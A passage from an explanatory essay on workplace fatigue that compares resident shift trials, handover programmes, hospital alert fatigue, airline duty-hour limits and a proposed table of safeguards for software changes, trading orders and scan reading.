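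The intensive-care trial counted errors and removed the longest shifts altogether, which makes its results more surprising. Each unit used both schedules at different times. Residents made serious errors more often on the shorter shifts, but they also had more patients, an average of 8.8 each compared with 6.7. When the researchers adjusted for the number of patients, the shorter shifts were no longer associated with more errors. The results also varied by hospital, with errors rising in three units, staying about the same in two and falling in one.

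Adjusting for workload doesn't rule out the schedule as a cause, because the new schedule increased the workload. The most likely explanation is that hospitals shortened shifts without adding enough residents to cover them. An earlier trial is consistent with this. In 2004, Christopher Landrigan, who also led the 2020 trial, reported that first-year residents in intensive care made 36% more serious errors on a traditional schedule than on one without long shifts. In that trial, four residents shared the work that three had done before.

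Shorter shifts also require more handovers. A hospital that covers a day with one 24-hour shift hands over each patient once, while a hospital that uses 12-hour shifts does so twice. At each handover, the incoming doctor may not learn, for example, that a patient's blood pressure has been falling since noon. In FIRST, 46% of residents under the standard limits said they had handed over patients in the middle of an active problem, compared with 32% under flexible rules.

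Better handovers can reduce the harm. In 2014 Amy Starmer and colleagues reported on a programme that trained residents at nine hospitals to hand over patients using a fixed structure. Medical errors fell by 23%, but the study compared each hospital before and after the change, so other improvements may have contributed.

An assistant could help here without estimating anyone's fatigue. It could draft the handover from the record, list unfinished tasks and have the outgoing doctor confirm the most important risks. It could do the same for software handovers. If a company makes the developer stop after six hours and a colleague takes over the database, the colleague needs to know why one customer's records must be kept.

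### Hospital alerts

A fatigue warning in a hospital would add to the many warnings clinicians already receive. Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats. They also found that responses to a new alert did not decline over time, which counts against simple desensitisation. The natural remedy is to remove repeated reminders about the same patient, since the clinician has usually already seen the information and decided what to do.

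The timing of alerts also matters. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else. One wanted a single alert when all of a patient's blood tests were back, so doctors wouldn't have to keep checking. Another said useless alerts caused no fatigue because nobody relied on them. That should worry hospitals, because a clinician who ignores every alert will also miss the important ones.

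Alarms from wearable monitors have a similar record. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of these alerts and found mainly negative effects in 30 of them. Frequent false alarms led nurses to ignore alerts, and in some cases staff switched them off. Nurses would probably also ignore or switch off a detector that often warned them they were tired, and its warnings could make them slower to respond to alarms about patients.

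*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes three remedies: ranking alerts by severity, requiring clinicians to give a reason for overriding the most serious ones, and using machine learning to suppress alerts a clinician is likely to ignore. Each has worked in single-site studies. The third is risky if clinicians are tired, because the software could learn to hide alerts they have been dismissing by mistake. Ranking by severity is safer because it depends on the danger to the patient, not on the clinician's habits.

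### Limits on hours instead of detection

Airlines deal with fatigue mainly by limiting hours. American rules let an airline schedule a two-pilot crew for a maximum of 9 to 14 hours on duty, depending on when they start and how many flights they make. The shortest limit applies to duties that begin between midnight and 4 a.m. Pilots must also have ten hours off beforehand, including the chance for eight hours of uninterrupted sleep. A pilot who feels too tired to fly safely must say so and may not fly, even if the schedule is legal.

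An hours limit has several advantages over a detector. Everyone knows the limit in advance, so the airline can arrange a replacement before anyone is exhausted. It treats people with unusual typing or eye movements like everyone else, and it requires no data about anyone's body. Workers also don't have to dispute a detector's result about whether they are tired.

The limit is also crude, since it grounds a pilot who feels fine after 14 hours but lets another fly after a sleepless night with a sick child. The duty to report fatigue is meant to cover the second case, but it relies on pilots' own judgement of their condition, which sleep loss can distort. Airlines may depart from the standard limits if they convince the regulator that their own fatigue-management system is at least as safe, so measurement can refine a limit without replacing it.

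Aviation also suits such limits unusually well because an airline controls the roster, a flight has a planned end, and the airline can delay departure if no rested crew is available. A hospital can't postpone its patients, so the results of the residents' trials depended on staffing and handovers. Freelance developers have no employer to set a roster for them.

A limit also needs a reliable record of hours. Lorry drivers in the European Union must take a 45-minute break after four and a half hours of driving, and a tachograph in the cab records when the vehicle moves. An AI assistant has no equivalent, because it can't count work done in meetings or in other tools. Employers should therefore set limits through schedules and on-call rotas. The assistant should apply those limits to particular actions, for example by asking for a second reviewer when someone past her limit tries to change a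 live system.

### What to do with the same estimate in each setting

Suppose a detector estimates that several people working at 3 a.m. each have a 20% chance of being impaired. The right action still differs among them, because the threshold for acting depends on how much harm a needless interruption does and how much a warranted one prevents.

Interrupting a developer who is editing a test file would prevent little harm, so the assistant should at most give her reminders she has chosen to receive. If she is about to delete customer records, a second person should already be checking her work, and an estimate of her fatigue is useful only as a reason to suggest waiting until morning. The estimate is irrelevant when a trader enters an enormous order, because the order should be stopped even if the trader is certainly unimpaired.

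For a radiologist, 20% might justify a second reading of a difficult scan, which delays the report by a few minutes. But sending home a resident who is looking after nine unstable children would leave someone else with her patients in the middle of the night, so it is usually safer to bring a senior doctor to the bedside and let the resident hand over properly in the morning.

The policies below reflect these differences. They rely mostly on the type of action, its size and the hours worked, because these signals are more reliable than a fatigue score. The numerical triggers are starting points for each organisation to test, since no trial has established the best values.

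| Setting | Signal | Trigger | Response | Who may override | What is recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software: edits the team can undo | Time in the session | A limit the user has chosen, such as three hours | A reminder at the next natural stopping point | The user | Only the normal history of the code |
| Software: changes to a live system | Type of action; hours worked and local time | Every irreversible change; between midnight and 4 a.m. or after ten hours' work, also an offer to wait | Backup, a question about the expected effect, and a second reviewer | The on-call lead, in an emergency; returning to the last working version needs no approval if no data would be lost | The command, its expected and actual effect, both reviewers and the reason for any override; no fatigue score |
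| Finance: trading orders | Value of the order | Above a fixed limit, such as $1 billion per basket | A hard block on the entire order | A risk officer who did not enter the order | The intended and entered values, the warnings displayed and who released the order |
| Medicine: reading scans | Hours on shift and number of scans read | Ten hours, or earlier if the volume is unusually high | No new routine scans; a second reading of urgent ones, without delaying emergency treatment | The senior radiologist on duty, if no one else can cover | Both readings, any disagreement and the hours worked, for planning rosters and not for appraisals |
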